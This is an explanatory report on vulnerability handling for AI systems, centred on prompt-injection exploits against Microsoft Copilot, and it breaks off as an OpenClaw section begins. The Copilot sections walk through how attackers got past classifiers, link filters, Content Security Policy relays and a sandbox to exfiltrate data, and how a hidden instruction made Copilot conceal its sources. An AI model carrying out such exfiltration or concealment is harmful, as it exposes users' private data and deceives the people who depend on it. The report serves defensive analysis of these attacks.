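# Operational security of AI systems: handling vulnerabilities that are found quickly and fixed slowly, and what security programmes must add

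## How vulnerabilities are normally handled, and why some AI vulnerabilities resist this

Operational security is the part of computer security that deals with systems already in use. It includes receiving reports of weaknesses, fixing them, watching for attacks and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. For an AI system, which includes a model and the software, data, tools and permissions around it, most of this work follows procedures that software makers developed for conventional programs. These procedures work well for many weaknesses in AI systems, but a security team can complete every step and still fail to remove others, of which prompt injection is the best known.

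The vocabulary comes from conventional security too. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, uses "weakness" for a type of bug or fault, and "vulnerability" for a weakness in a particular system that somebody could exploit. An attacker who exploits one breaks confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether data and behaviour stay correct) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). "Flaw" is broader and covers any behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a flaw with no attacker, from the case files of Google's security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent (a model that acts through tools) fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to an online service in under an hour.

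### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose a small company sells a catalogue program that thousands of online shops install. When a visitor searches for "lamp", the program puts the word in quotation marks inside a command in SQL, the language used to query databases, and sends the command to the database. If a search includes a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the search term and reads whatever follows as part of the command. An attacker can use this to make the search page return the customer table. This vulnerability is called SQL injection, and security researchers have known about it since the 1990s.

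In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds the bug reports it privately to the company and delays publication for an agreed time, often around 90 days, so that the company can fix it first. The company's staff then triage the report by reproducing the attack, checking whether someone has already reported it, deciding whether it breaks the program's security, and finding the programmers who own the code.

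Triage is under heavy strain. At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026), which oversees the public numbering of vulnerabilities, asked people across the field what AI tools had changed. Some described at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of the new reports were duplicates, or were well written but wrong. According to the summary of their answers, triage is the main bottleneck, and teams often cannot fix the real vulnerabilities fast enough either. The organisers treated the polling as a trial run, so the results indicate the direction of change but do not reliably measure its size.

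Next comes a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the analyst first rates how easy the attack is. The search-box attack works over the internet (weight 0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no action by a victim (0.85). The formula multiplies these weights by a constant: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9. The analyst then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as 0, 0.22 or 0.56. An attacker who can read everything and change nothing gives 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6. The two parts add up to a little under 7.5, and the standard rounds up, so the bug scores 7.5, or "high". If the attacker could also alter and delete the data, the second part would rise to 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.9 and the score to 9.8, "critical". (These constants apply where the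 damage stays within the vulnerable component. Version 4.0, from 2023, drops the formula and keeps the scale.)

The bug also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the numbering system, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Software vendors and other organisations act as numbering authorities, and the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* govern how they determine that a vulnerability exists, assign the number, notify others and write the record. The researcher, the vendor and a shop's administrator can use the number to confirm that they are talking about the same bug. The administrator cannot tell from the number whether to deal with that bug first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable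 said at the July forum.

Meanwhile a programmer writes the patch. The program now uses a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database can no longer run anything the visitor types as a command, so one small change defeats every version of the attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

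The company then publishes an advisory, a notice with the CVE number, the score, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. The shops still have to install the fix, and until they do, attackers can use the advisory too. For software that runs on the provider's own servers, as most AI assistants do, the provider installs the fix, and customers have little to do and little they can check. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a policy brief on how the industry finds, discloses and repairs weaknesses in cloud services, judges the present arrangements inadequate and notes that cloud providers operate without public accountability.

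### Systemic and incidental vulnerabilities

The search-box bug is an incidental vulnerability, meaning a discrete mistake in code, configuration or deployment that a patch can remove. A systemic vulnerability follows from how a model learns or how a system is designed, so individual patches do not remove it. These working terms are not an official classification. They sort vulnerabilities by whether a patch can remove them, regardless of whether they involve AI.

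Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) on AI supply chains gives examples of both. Developers share trained models as files, and an attacker can add code that runs when somebody loads the file. This vulnerability is incidental, even though it belongs to an AI component, because developers can remove it by using file formats that cannot carry executable code, and these rarely have significant drawbacks. Data poisoning is harder to fix. An attacker who tampers with training data can change how the resulting model behaves, sometimes only when a particular trigger appears. The size and complexity of the datasets make the tampering hard to find, and a developer who does find it has no faulty line of code to correct.

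Real cases often mix systemic and incidental vulnerabilities. In one of the Mandiant tests that Help Net Security describes, testers talked to a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories. They convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository of their own. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code and push it to the testers' account. The assistant's openness to a false story is systemic. The rule that approved all of GitHub is incidental, and an administrator can limit it to the company's own accounts, which were all it needed. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) treats conventional vulnerabilities as possible entry points for attacks on the model, and attacks on the model as a way to make a conventional breach worse.

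### Prompt injection and the single stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete. When an AI office assistant summarises an email, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The model may therefore carry out an instruction written in the email.

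Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user words a request to make the model produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim and may never see the injected text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues against treating the two attacks as alike, as many security professionals do. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference, but a language model has no such difference to enforce. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives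 its instructions and the CV as one run of text from which to predict the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking the data as data and scanning for attacks all try to add a boundary that the underlying technology lacks. The post therefore concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection.

David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy". This is an old term for a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. A language model, on this account, is "inherently confusable", so the people who build with it should reduce the likelihood and the impact of an attack and plan for the risk that remains. The post recommends:

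- safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces
- lowering the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an assistant working through strangers' email has no access to powerful tools
- logs of the model's tool use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be visible
- suspicion of any product that promises to stop prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase

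Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the post suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

This argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove anything about every future design, so David C hedges accordingly ("may never"). It is also about the model, which leaves room for firm guarantees about the system. If an assistant that reads strangers' email has no means of sending anything out, no injected sentence can make it send the customer table to an attacker. Restrictions like this are compensating controls, which limit the damage from a weakness that nobody can remove. But an assistant that cannot send anything is much less useful, and customers mostly buy agents for what they can do.

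The history of SQL injection is the other reason for the post's pessimistic title. Attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into much of the web without protecting it. Those developers at least had a fix they could adopt, but it still took a decade of breaches to produce better habits and defaults. David C expects a similar wave if developers embed language models as carelessly.

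### RAND's map of weaknesses

Prompt injection is one weakness among many, and some of the others are just as hard to fix. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues organised their study, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (RAND, July 2026), around the components of a generative AI system, whereas most earlier catalogues started from attacks. They examined where and how vulnerabilities arise in each component, from the training data and the step that splits text into tokens, through the layers of the neural network, to the user interfaces.

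RAND researchers identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they emerge from statistical learning, the make-up of the data or trade-offs in training, and many can be only partly patched. The researchers note that conventional computing also has architectural weaknesses that persist from version to version, but they consider the AI ones harder to characterise, detect and repair.

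RAND ranks training data as the greatest overall risk, since poisoned or unverified data can introduce a weakness that spreads to every deployment of the model. User-facing interfaces, including the model's context window and the systems that fetch documents into it, are also major points of exposure. Mandiant's testers still find prompt injection to be a primary way into companies' AI systems. The two findings are compatible because RAND analysed components and gave weight to how far a weakness spreads and how long it lasts, while testers use whatever attack works at the time, and few of them are in a position to poison a training set.

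### The same cycle with a prompt injection in it

Suppose the shop adds an assistant that reads customers' messages and can look up orders, and a researcher gets it to reveal other people's addresses by putting instructions in a message. Each stage of the cycle is harder to carry out for this vulnerability.

A report of an AI vulnerability contains less new information than a report of an ordinary one. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the known attacks on AI apply to almost any model, so it is more useful to learn which attacks somebody has made work, and against what. During triage, an attack may succeed once and then fail four times, which is why Alhajjar and colleagues ask for tests that measure how often an attack works over many trials. The severity score depends heavily on where the system is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system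 confuse red and green, which is dangerous in a self-driving car but hardly matters at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

Whether AI vulnerabilities should receive CVE numbers is disputed. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) had already considered what would follow if flaws in machine-learning algorithms received them. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers exist for discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that numbering something true of all models doesn't help anyone identify what to repair. However, under the numbering rules, an authority cannot refuse a number merely because the technology is AI, and MITRE lists the improper handling of input to language models in its catalogue of software weaknesses. Much of the dispute goes away when the number is assigned to a product. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group thought that most issues arise in applications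 of models and few in the models themselves. For example, a flaw that makes a shop's AI assistant reveal addresses is specific enough to number, and a programmer can act on it by removing the assistant's access to other customers' orders.

The cycle stops working as intended at the patch stage. The company can filter out the researcher's wording, or retrain the model so that similar wordings fail more often, but a different wording may still get through. This also undermines coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher keeps quiet because a fix is on its way. Bieringer and colleagues say it is an open question how to disclose responsibly when a fix may never come. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that everyone can use them for the next round of hardening.

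### Does the mechanism matter?

Some people in security think AI vulnerabilities don't need this special treatment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of vendors' reporting policies, sets out the argument that a command that leaks sensitive data has broken confidentiality, whether it went through a database or a language model. On this view, a vendor can keep asking which security property has failed and needs no separate category for AI. *Building Trust* (2024) likewise defines an AI security vulnerability by its harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) takes the middle position that standard risk management frameworks can cover AI vulnerabilities but may need extending.

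The outcome-based view is right about the early stages of the cycle. It gives a vendor a clear reason to accept the researcher's report on the shop assistant and to rate it as seriously as an SQL injection that leaks the same addresses. It also guards against the excuse that a fault doesn't count if it lies in the nature of AI. But it doesn't help the company decide when the work is finished. The company can close the SQL ticket when the patch ships, but the prompt-injection ticket has no equivalent point, and a company that closes it anyway loses track of a risk it still carries. Piao and colleagues add that researchers have long thought conventional computers are also too complex to secure completely. That weakens the idea that AI is unique, and it is a good reason to separate vulnerabilities by whether a patch can remove them rather than by technology.

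### What a maturity model is for

A company that carries such risks for years needs to judge how well it manages them, usually with a security maturity model, a graded list of practices that an organisation uses to rate its security programme and plan improvements. For vulnerability handling, the lowest grade might require only that somebody reads incoming reports. A middle grade might add repair deadlines based on severity, and the highest might require the organisation to measure its repair times and act on them. The organisation identifies its current grade, chooses a target that suits its risks (rarely the highest in everything) and uses the gap to decide what to fund next. The model also gives managers, auditors and customers a common scale. But these grades mostly measure how reliably an organisation completes the vulnerability-handling cycle, so a company could earn the top grade for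 patching while its assistant remained as open to prompt injection as it was at launch. To reflect the assistant's real condition, a grade would have to cover what the assistant can reach, how soon anyone would notice misuse, and who has accepted the remaining risk. Newer maturity models written for AI, from OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance among others, aim to address this kind of omission.

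## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026: the same kind of flaw fixed repeatedly

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that companies can add to Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software. When an employee asks it to summarise the week's email, for example, Copilot searches everything the employee has permission to open, including the mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. It then places the most relevant passages in the model's context beside the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone can email the employee, so a stranger's words can end up in the same context as the company's confidential files.

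Microsoft also offers Copilot Personal, a consumer assistant that is easy to confuse with Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a flaw in one may not exist in the other. Copilot Personal works with the user's conversations, a stored memory of facts about them, and any outside services they have connected, such as Gmail. Between January 2025 and August 2026, outside researchers reported at least seven ways to make one of the two assistants send private data to an attacker, and Microsoft fixed all seven.

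### EchoLeak: one email against four safeguards

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account. An attacker with no access to the company sends an employee an email that looks like routine business. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot's search picks out the email as relevant, and the model follows the instructions in it. Data from the model's context then leaves the company. The attack is "zero-click" because the victim does nothing beyond using Copilot normally.

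Copilot retrieves passages that resemble the question, so an email about one subject would rarely come up. The researchers sent a long email that covered many common office subjects and repeated the instructions under each, and Copilot retrieved it in answer to a variety of questions.

Microsoft had foreseen much of this and had built several safeguards. One was an input classifier, a separate program that Microsoft calls XPIA (for "cross-prompt injection attack"), which was supposed to block incoming text that looked like an instruction to an AI. The researchers worded their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can take any subject, tone or language. A more basic difficulty is that much legitimate email also asks its reader to do something.

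Copilot could not send email itself, so the attackers needed another way to get data out. Text added to the end of a web address reaches the server and appears in its logs, so if Copilot's answer included a link to the attackers' server with a secret attached, a click would deliver the secret. Microsoft's software therefore removed external links from Copilot's answers. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised the usual one but missed others.

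The user still has to click a link, but a browser requests each image as soon as it displays the page, and the gap in the link filter let images through as well. The browser then applied a Content Security Policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. Ravia prints the list, which has 29 distinct entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. One of the entries, a Teams service, would fetch the content of any address it was given. The browser asked Teams for the image, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint in the same way, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

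The remaining safeguard was that Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which would have pointed the employee to the strange email. The email included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. At worst, the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

The link filter and the image policy each failed through incidental mistakes that a programmer could correct. The classifier's failure is systemic, because language models have no firm line between instructions and data. Ravia calls the core of the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is the same problem as the confused deputy in David C's post. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, matched the steps of the attack chain to controls in the US government's standard security catalogue,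 including input validation, least privilege and control of information flows. The relevant controls were therefore already familiar, but customers could not have applied them on Microsoft's behalf. To the finders' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows initial repair work in April, a fix on Microsoft's own servers in May, and the advisory and the research published together on 11 June. Aim published the details only after Microsoft had dealt with the vulnerability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. The coordinated disclosure went well, but the repair mostly addressed the ways data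 could leave. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from external content, and mention reports of a new option to keep external communications away from Copilot in some contexts.

### Three attacks that start with a link

Varonis, a data security company, reported the next three cases, none of which needed an email in the victim's mailbox. A link to Copilot can include a question, which is already filled in when the assistant opens. Varonis calls the abuse of this feature "parameter-to-prompt injection". The attacker writes the question, the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and the model receives the attacker's words as the user's own request.

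Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal. The assistant's safeguards against putting private data into web requests covered only the first request, so the researchers asked it to do every action twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but let it through on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so nobody could tell from the link which data the attacker was after, and the exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

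A few months later, the same opening worked on the enterprise product. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, says this surprised the Varonis team because business customers are supposed to have extra guardrails. In SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), the link made Copilot's enterprise search find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines often contain one-time security codes. Microsoft's software converted such markup into harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished its answer. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it had already requested the image. The Content Security Policy permitted Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address, including the attacker's. Ravia had published a list that included Bing's domain a year earlier.

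Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returns to Copilot Personal (CVE-2026-24301). A question in a link now only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter to submit it. The researchers asked Copilot why a prompt could not submit itself. Copilot kept refusing to help but gave a technical reason each time, and in one refusal it mentioned an undocumented setting that was meant to be disabled. When the researchers added that setting to a link, the prompt ran on its own. It could read the user's connected Gmail and send the contents out through Copilot's ability to fetch and summarise web pages.

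CoSnitch also let hidden text on a prepared web page write an instruction into Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instruction survived password changes and new sessions until the user found and deleted it. Varonis used this to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless. A patch that blocks new entries does not remove existing ones, so the user or Microsoft has to clear those separately. Microsoft did not disclose how it fixed CoSnitch, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

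Reprompt was in a different product from EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so The Next Web overstates the case when it describes the three as a sequence in which each attack got past the protection that the previous fix should have established. A more useful criticism is that Microsoft knew from August 2025 that a prompt in a link could run by itself in Copilot Personal, but still allowed this in its enterprise search in 2026. Variant analysis, the established practice of searching other products for a mistake found in one, would have been especially worthwhile here because self-submitting links are an incidental weakness. Microsoft can remove them completely by making the user press Enter, but it can't completely remove the weakness behind EchoLeak.

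### ReLeak: the EchoLeak team returns

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers joined Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot.

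The way in was again an email that the victim never had to open. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes the team's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction and followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Microsoft's classifier did not stop it. The team then found three ways out:

- **Images (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential text in an image address, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. TechRadar names Teams as the relay, while Infosecurity Magazine and others name Bing.
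- **Generated documents (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a file that contained an address with the data in it. When the file was saved to Microsoft's storage, background software that processes new files visited the address. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- **Code (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes. In practice, settings inside the sandbox steered programs through an intermediary, and a program could delete those settings and connect directly.

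Each exit worked independently, so closing one would have left an attacker with two. Generating documents and running code make Copilot more useful, but each added its own connection to the outside world.

### How long the fixes took

Most published dates give only a month, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible intervals. Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, but the date of each report is not public. The last column names the route that stopped working, because Microsoft has said little about how the repairs work.

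| Case | Product | Reported | Fixed | Days between | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | Link and image formats that the filter missed |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | 123–183 | Leaks through repeated web requests |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not published | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown | Images requested before the answer was complete |
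| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | Self-submitting links and leaks through page summaries |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 | Network access from the sandbox |
| ReLeak, documents | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 | Addresses in generated files |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 | Image requests through Bing |

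Taler's write-up of SearchLeak gives no report date. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, 35 days before it published the advisory. Those 35 days are a minimum for the repair time only if Microsoft reserved the number for this flaw, and large vendors often reserve numbers in blocks.

These figures show no clear trend. Only the sandbox flaw was certainly fixed in less than the customary 90 days, and CoSnitch took at least two and a half times that long. The sandbox flaw was the most conventional of the ReLeak flaws, and Microsoft could presumably fix it in one place. The document and image routes may have taken longer to fix because they ran through other Microsoft services that have legitimate reasons to open web addresses, but Microsoft hasn't explained the difference.

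Researchers waited for a fix before publishing in every case, so customers could not protect themselves until then. Someone who had connected Gmail to Copilot Personal in December 2025 had no reason to disconnect it before August. Customers learned little after the fix either. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the SearchLeak advisory, says that the company had already fully dealt with the flaw and was publishing the entry for transparency. It gives only one sentence of technical description. Two of the three ReLeak entries were still just reserved numbers when the research came out.

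### What counts as a vulnerability, and how serious it is

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems grades a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, it is Important, one grade lower. Microsoft uses the classification as guidance and also considers how easy the attack is.

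Getting a service to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is not a vulnerability under these rules. Previously, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scheme in 2023, listed prompt extraction among the new types of vulnerability. The 2023 post excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees, and classed inserting text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if it substantially changes what the model does. Offensive or dangerous content is listed separately, without severity grades.

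The current definition requires an injection to have "a specific security impact", which is the outcome-based view that Piao and colleagues describe. This keeps trivial reports out of the queue, but it also means that Microsoft usually records a complete route from entry to exit as the flaw. ReLeak received three CVE numbers for three exits and none for the weakness they share, Copilot's failure to separate an outsider's text from legitimate instructions. Someone counting closed entries would see three problems solved. Numbering only what a programmer can repair is reasonable, but the shared weakness still needs to be recorded somewhere, and the CVE system has no place for it.

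Ordinary software flaws in Copilot fit the CVE system much better than prompt injection does. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an index of the product's CVE entries, lists a July 2026 flaw in how the software handled incoming data, which let a logged-in attacker run code. It scored 9.9 for severity, higher than any of the prompt-injection cases, and a conventional patch can remove it.

The numerical scores for prompt injection are less dependable. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both applied CVSS version 3.1 correctly, but they differed on what the attacker reached. The database scored EchoLeak like the search-box bug, with everything readable and nothing altered. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data. With those ratings, the impact score is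 4.7, the ease-of-attack score stays at 3.9, and the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08, so (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3. A CVSS score depends partly on whether an attack crosses from one component into another, and analysts can reasonably disagree about that for an assistant whose job is to read across a company's mail, files and chats.

Microsoft's advisory labels SearchLeak Critical but scores it 6.5, which is "medium" on the CVSS scale. The score is low because the victim has to click, which reduces the user-interaction weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and the exploitability score from 3.9 to 2.8. Adding 3.6 for impact gives a little over 6.4, which the standard rounds up to 6.5. The label is also higher than Microsoft's own AI table implies, since a one-click theft of data should be Important. Microsoft evidently gave more weight to something else, perhaps how easily the attack could be carried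 out, but the advisory gives no reason.

The Next Web reported that the national database's score matched Microsoft's 6.5. However, the change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows a second assessment, dated 8 June, which scores 7.5 because it assumes no action by the victim. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) attributes the 7.5 to the database. Varonis's account makes clear that the attack needs a click, so the second assessment looks like an error, though an understandable one because Microsoft published only one sentence. The vuln.today page also includes an automatically generated guess that the attack starts with a poisoned email, which fits EchoLeak far better than SearchLeak.

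A security team that patches in order of CVSS score would therefore have placed SearchLeak anywhere from the middle of its list to near the top. This matters little for patching, because Microsoft repairs the service itself, but it matters more when a company uses past scores to decide how much access to give Copilot. The severity of ReLeak's code flaw is similarly unclear. Infosecurity Magazine calls its score of 8.6 high-severity, as CVSS does, while *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw Critical.

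### Closing exits or taking away an ability

Most of the repairs in the table blocked one particular route by which data could leave. A different approach is to remove one of the three abilities that an assistant must have at the same time for an injected instruction to steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails however cleverly the attacker words the email.

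In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a working rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things. This matters for an agent that can delete files, since an attacker may want to destroy data rather than steal it. But the rule still allows an agent to read strangers' messages and change things if it has no access to sensitive systems or private data, and such an agent could do damage.

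For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the drawbacks of following the rule differ greatly depending on which ability is removed. Without private data, Copilot would be a general chatbot and companies would have little reason to buy it. Without untrusted content, it could not summarise a message from a customer or a supplier. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may overlook relevant information if external communications are restricted. Partial restrictions on private data are possible but hard to maintain. Copilot sees only what the employee has permission to see, but many companies have old sharing settings that give employees access to far more than anybody intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, who compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole".

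Removing outside communication seems least disruptive, at least for questions and answers. An employee who asks for a summary loses little if the answer can't load pictures from the web. Copilot could apply the restriction only when a session contains text from an outsider, so that work on internal documents kept every feature. The restriction becomes more disruptive as Copilot takes on more tasks. An assistant that reads a supplier's email, checks the contract and replies to the supplier needs all three abilities, so the employee would have to approve each reply. People who approve dozens of messages a day soon stop reading them carefully, which weakens the protection.

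The Copilot cases also show how hard it is to establish that an assistant has no outside communication. Microsoft's Content Security Policy already blocked all destinations except a short permitted list, but it failed because some permitted services would contact any address on request. Taler recommends treating every permitted service that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way out. The document route in ReLeak is harder to cover because Copilot only saved a file, and a different program sent the request to the attacker, possibly after the conversation had ended. A rule about sessions would have missed it unless it also restricted any file that Copilot wrote after reading an outsider's text.

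The entry point has to be defined just as broadly. Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch put the attacker's words where the user's own question belongs, so a system that restricts Copilot only when it reads external email would have treated those words as trusted.

Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies a different threat, hidden instructions that lie dormant in agents until something activates them, but its term "cut set" is useful here. A cut set is a group of controls that together interrupt every path to the damage. Matsuoka argues that filtering prompts cannot do this alone, and relies most on controls that work independently of the model. Closing EchoLeak's exits cut the paths that Aim had found. Blocking outside communication in any session that contains untrusted text would also cut undiscovered paths, provided that the designers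 identify every service that can pass a request on.

### Too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato, like Varonis and Zenity, sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in a pessimistic conclusion, but its main evidence is easy to check. Until mid-November 2026, seventeen months after EchoLeak became public, an email from a stranger could still make Copilot leak data, and the image route went through a Microsoft relay, as before.

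In July 2025, a few weeks after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft had described its own layered approach to prompt injection. Carefully written system prompts and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, make injections less likely to succeed. Classifiers look for the ones that remain. Other measures do not depend on a model's judgement, such as blocking known methods of exfiltration, asking the user for consent, and limiting which data Copilot can reach. Microsoft acknowledged that the model-based layers work only some of the time, and relied on the others to keep a successful injection from harming customers.

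That is a sound design, and the layers did make the attackers' work harder. EchoLeak needed several bypasses in a row, and Copilot refused the plainly worded instructions in Cato's later tests. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers know of any customer who lost data in these attacks. Microsoft's word on this is fairly strong evidence, because it runs the servers and can search its records. The word of outsiders is weaker evidence, because in CoSnitch the outgoing request looked the same as any other request Copilot makes for a web page.

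ReLeak exposed a weakness in the layer that was supposed to hold when the others failed, because blocking known methods of exfiltration leaves unknown ones open. The researchers' AI agents helped to find three such methods, which Cato reported within about three weeks of one another, and Microsoft took until mid-November to close them all. Cato also found that Copilot did not ask the victim before sending data out, which suggests that the consent layer did not cover these routes. Bargury advises customers to assume that agents will find sensitive data or misread what a user wants, and to focus on detecting this and reacting fast. For Copilot, that depends heavily on Microsoft, because the suspicious requests in these attacks often came from Microsoft's own servers, which customers cannot monitor.

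## OpenClaw: hundreds of security advisories in a few months

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, so each user has to install any fix its maintainers publish. Microsoft can repair Copilot for every customer at once because it runs Copilot on its own servers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By 26 August its code repository had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 80,000 changes, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

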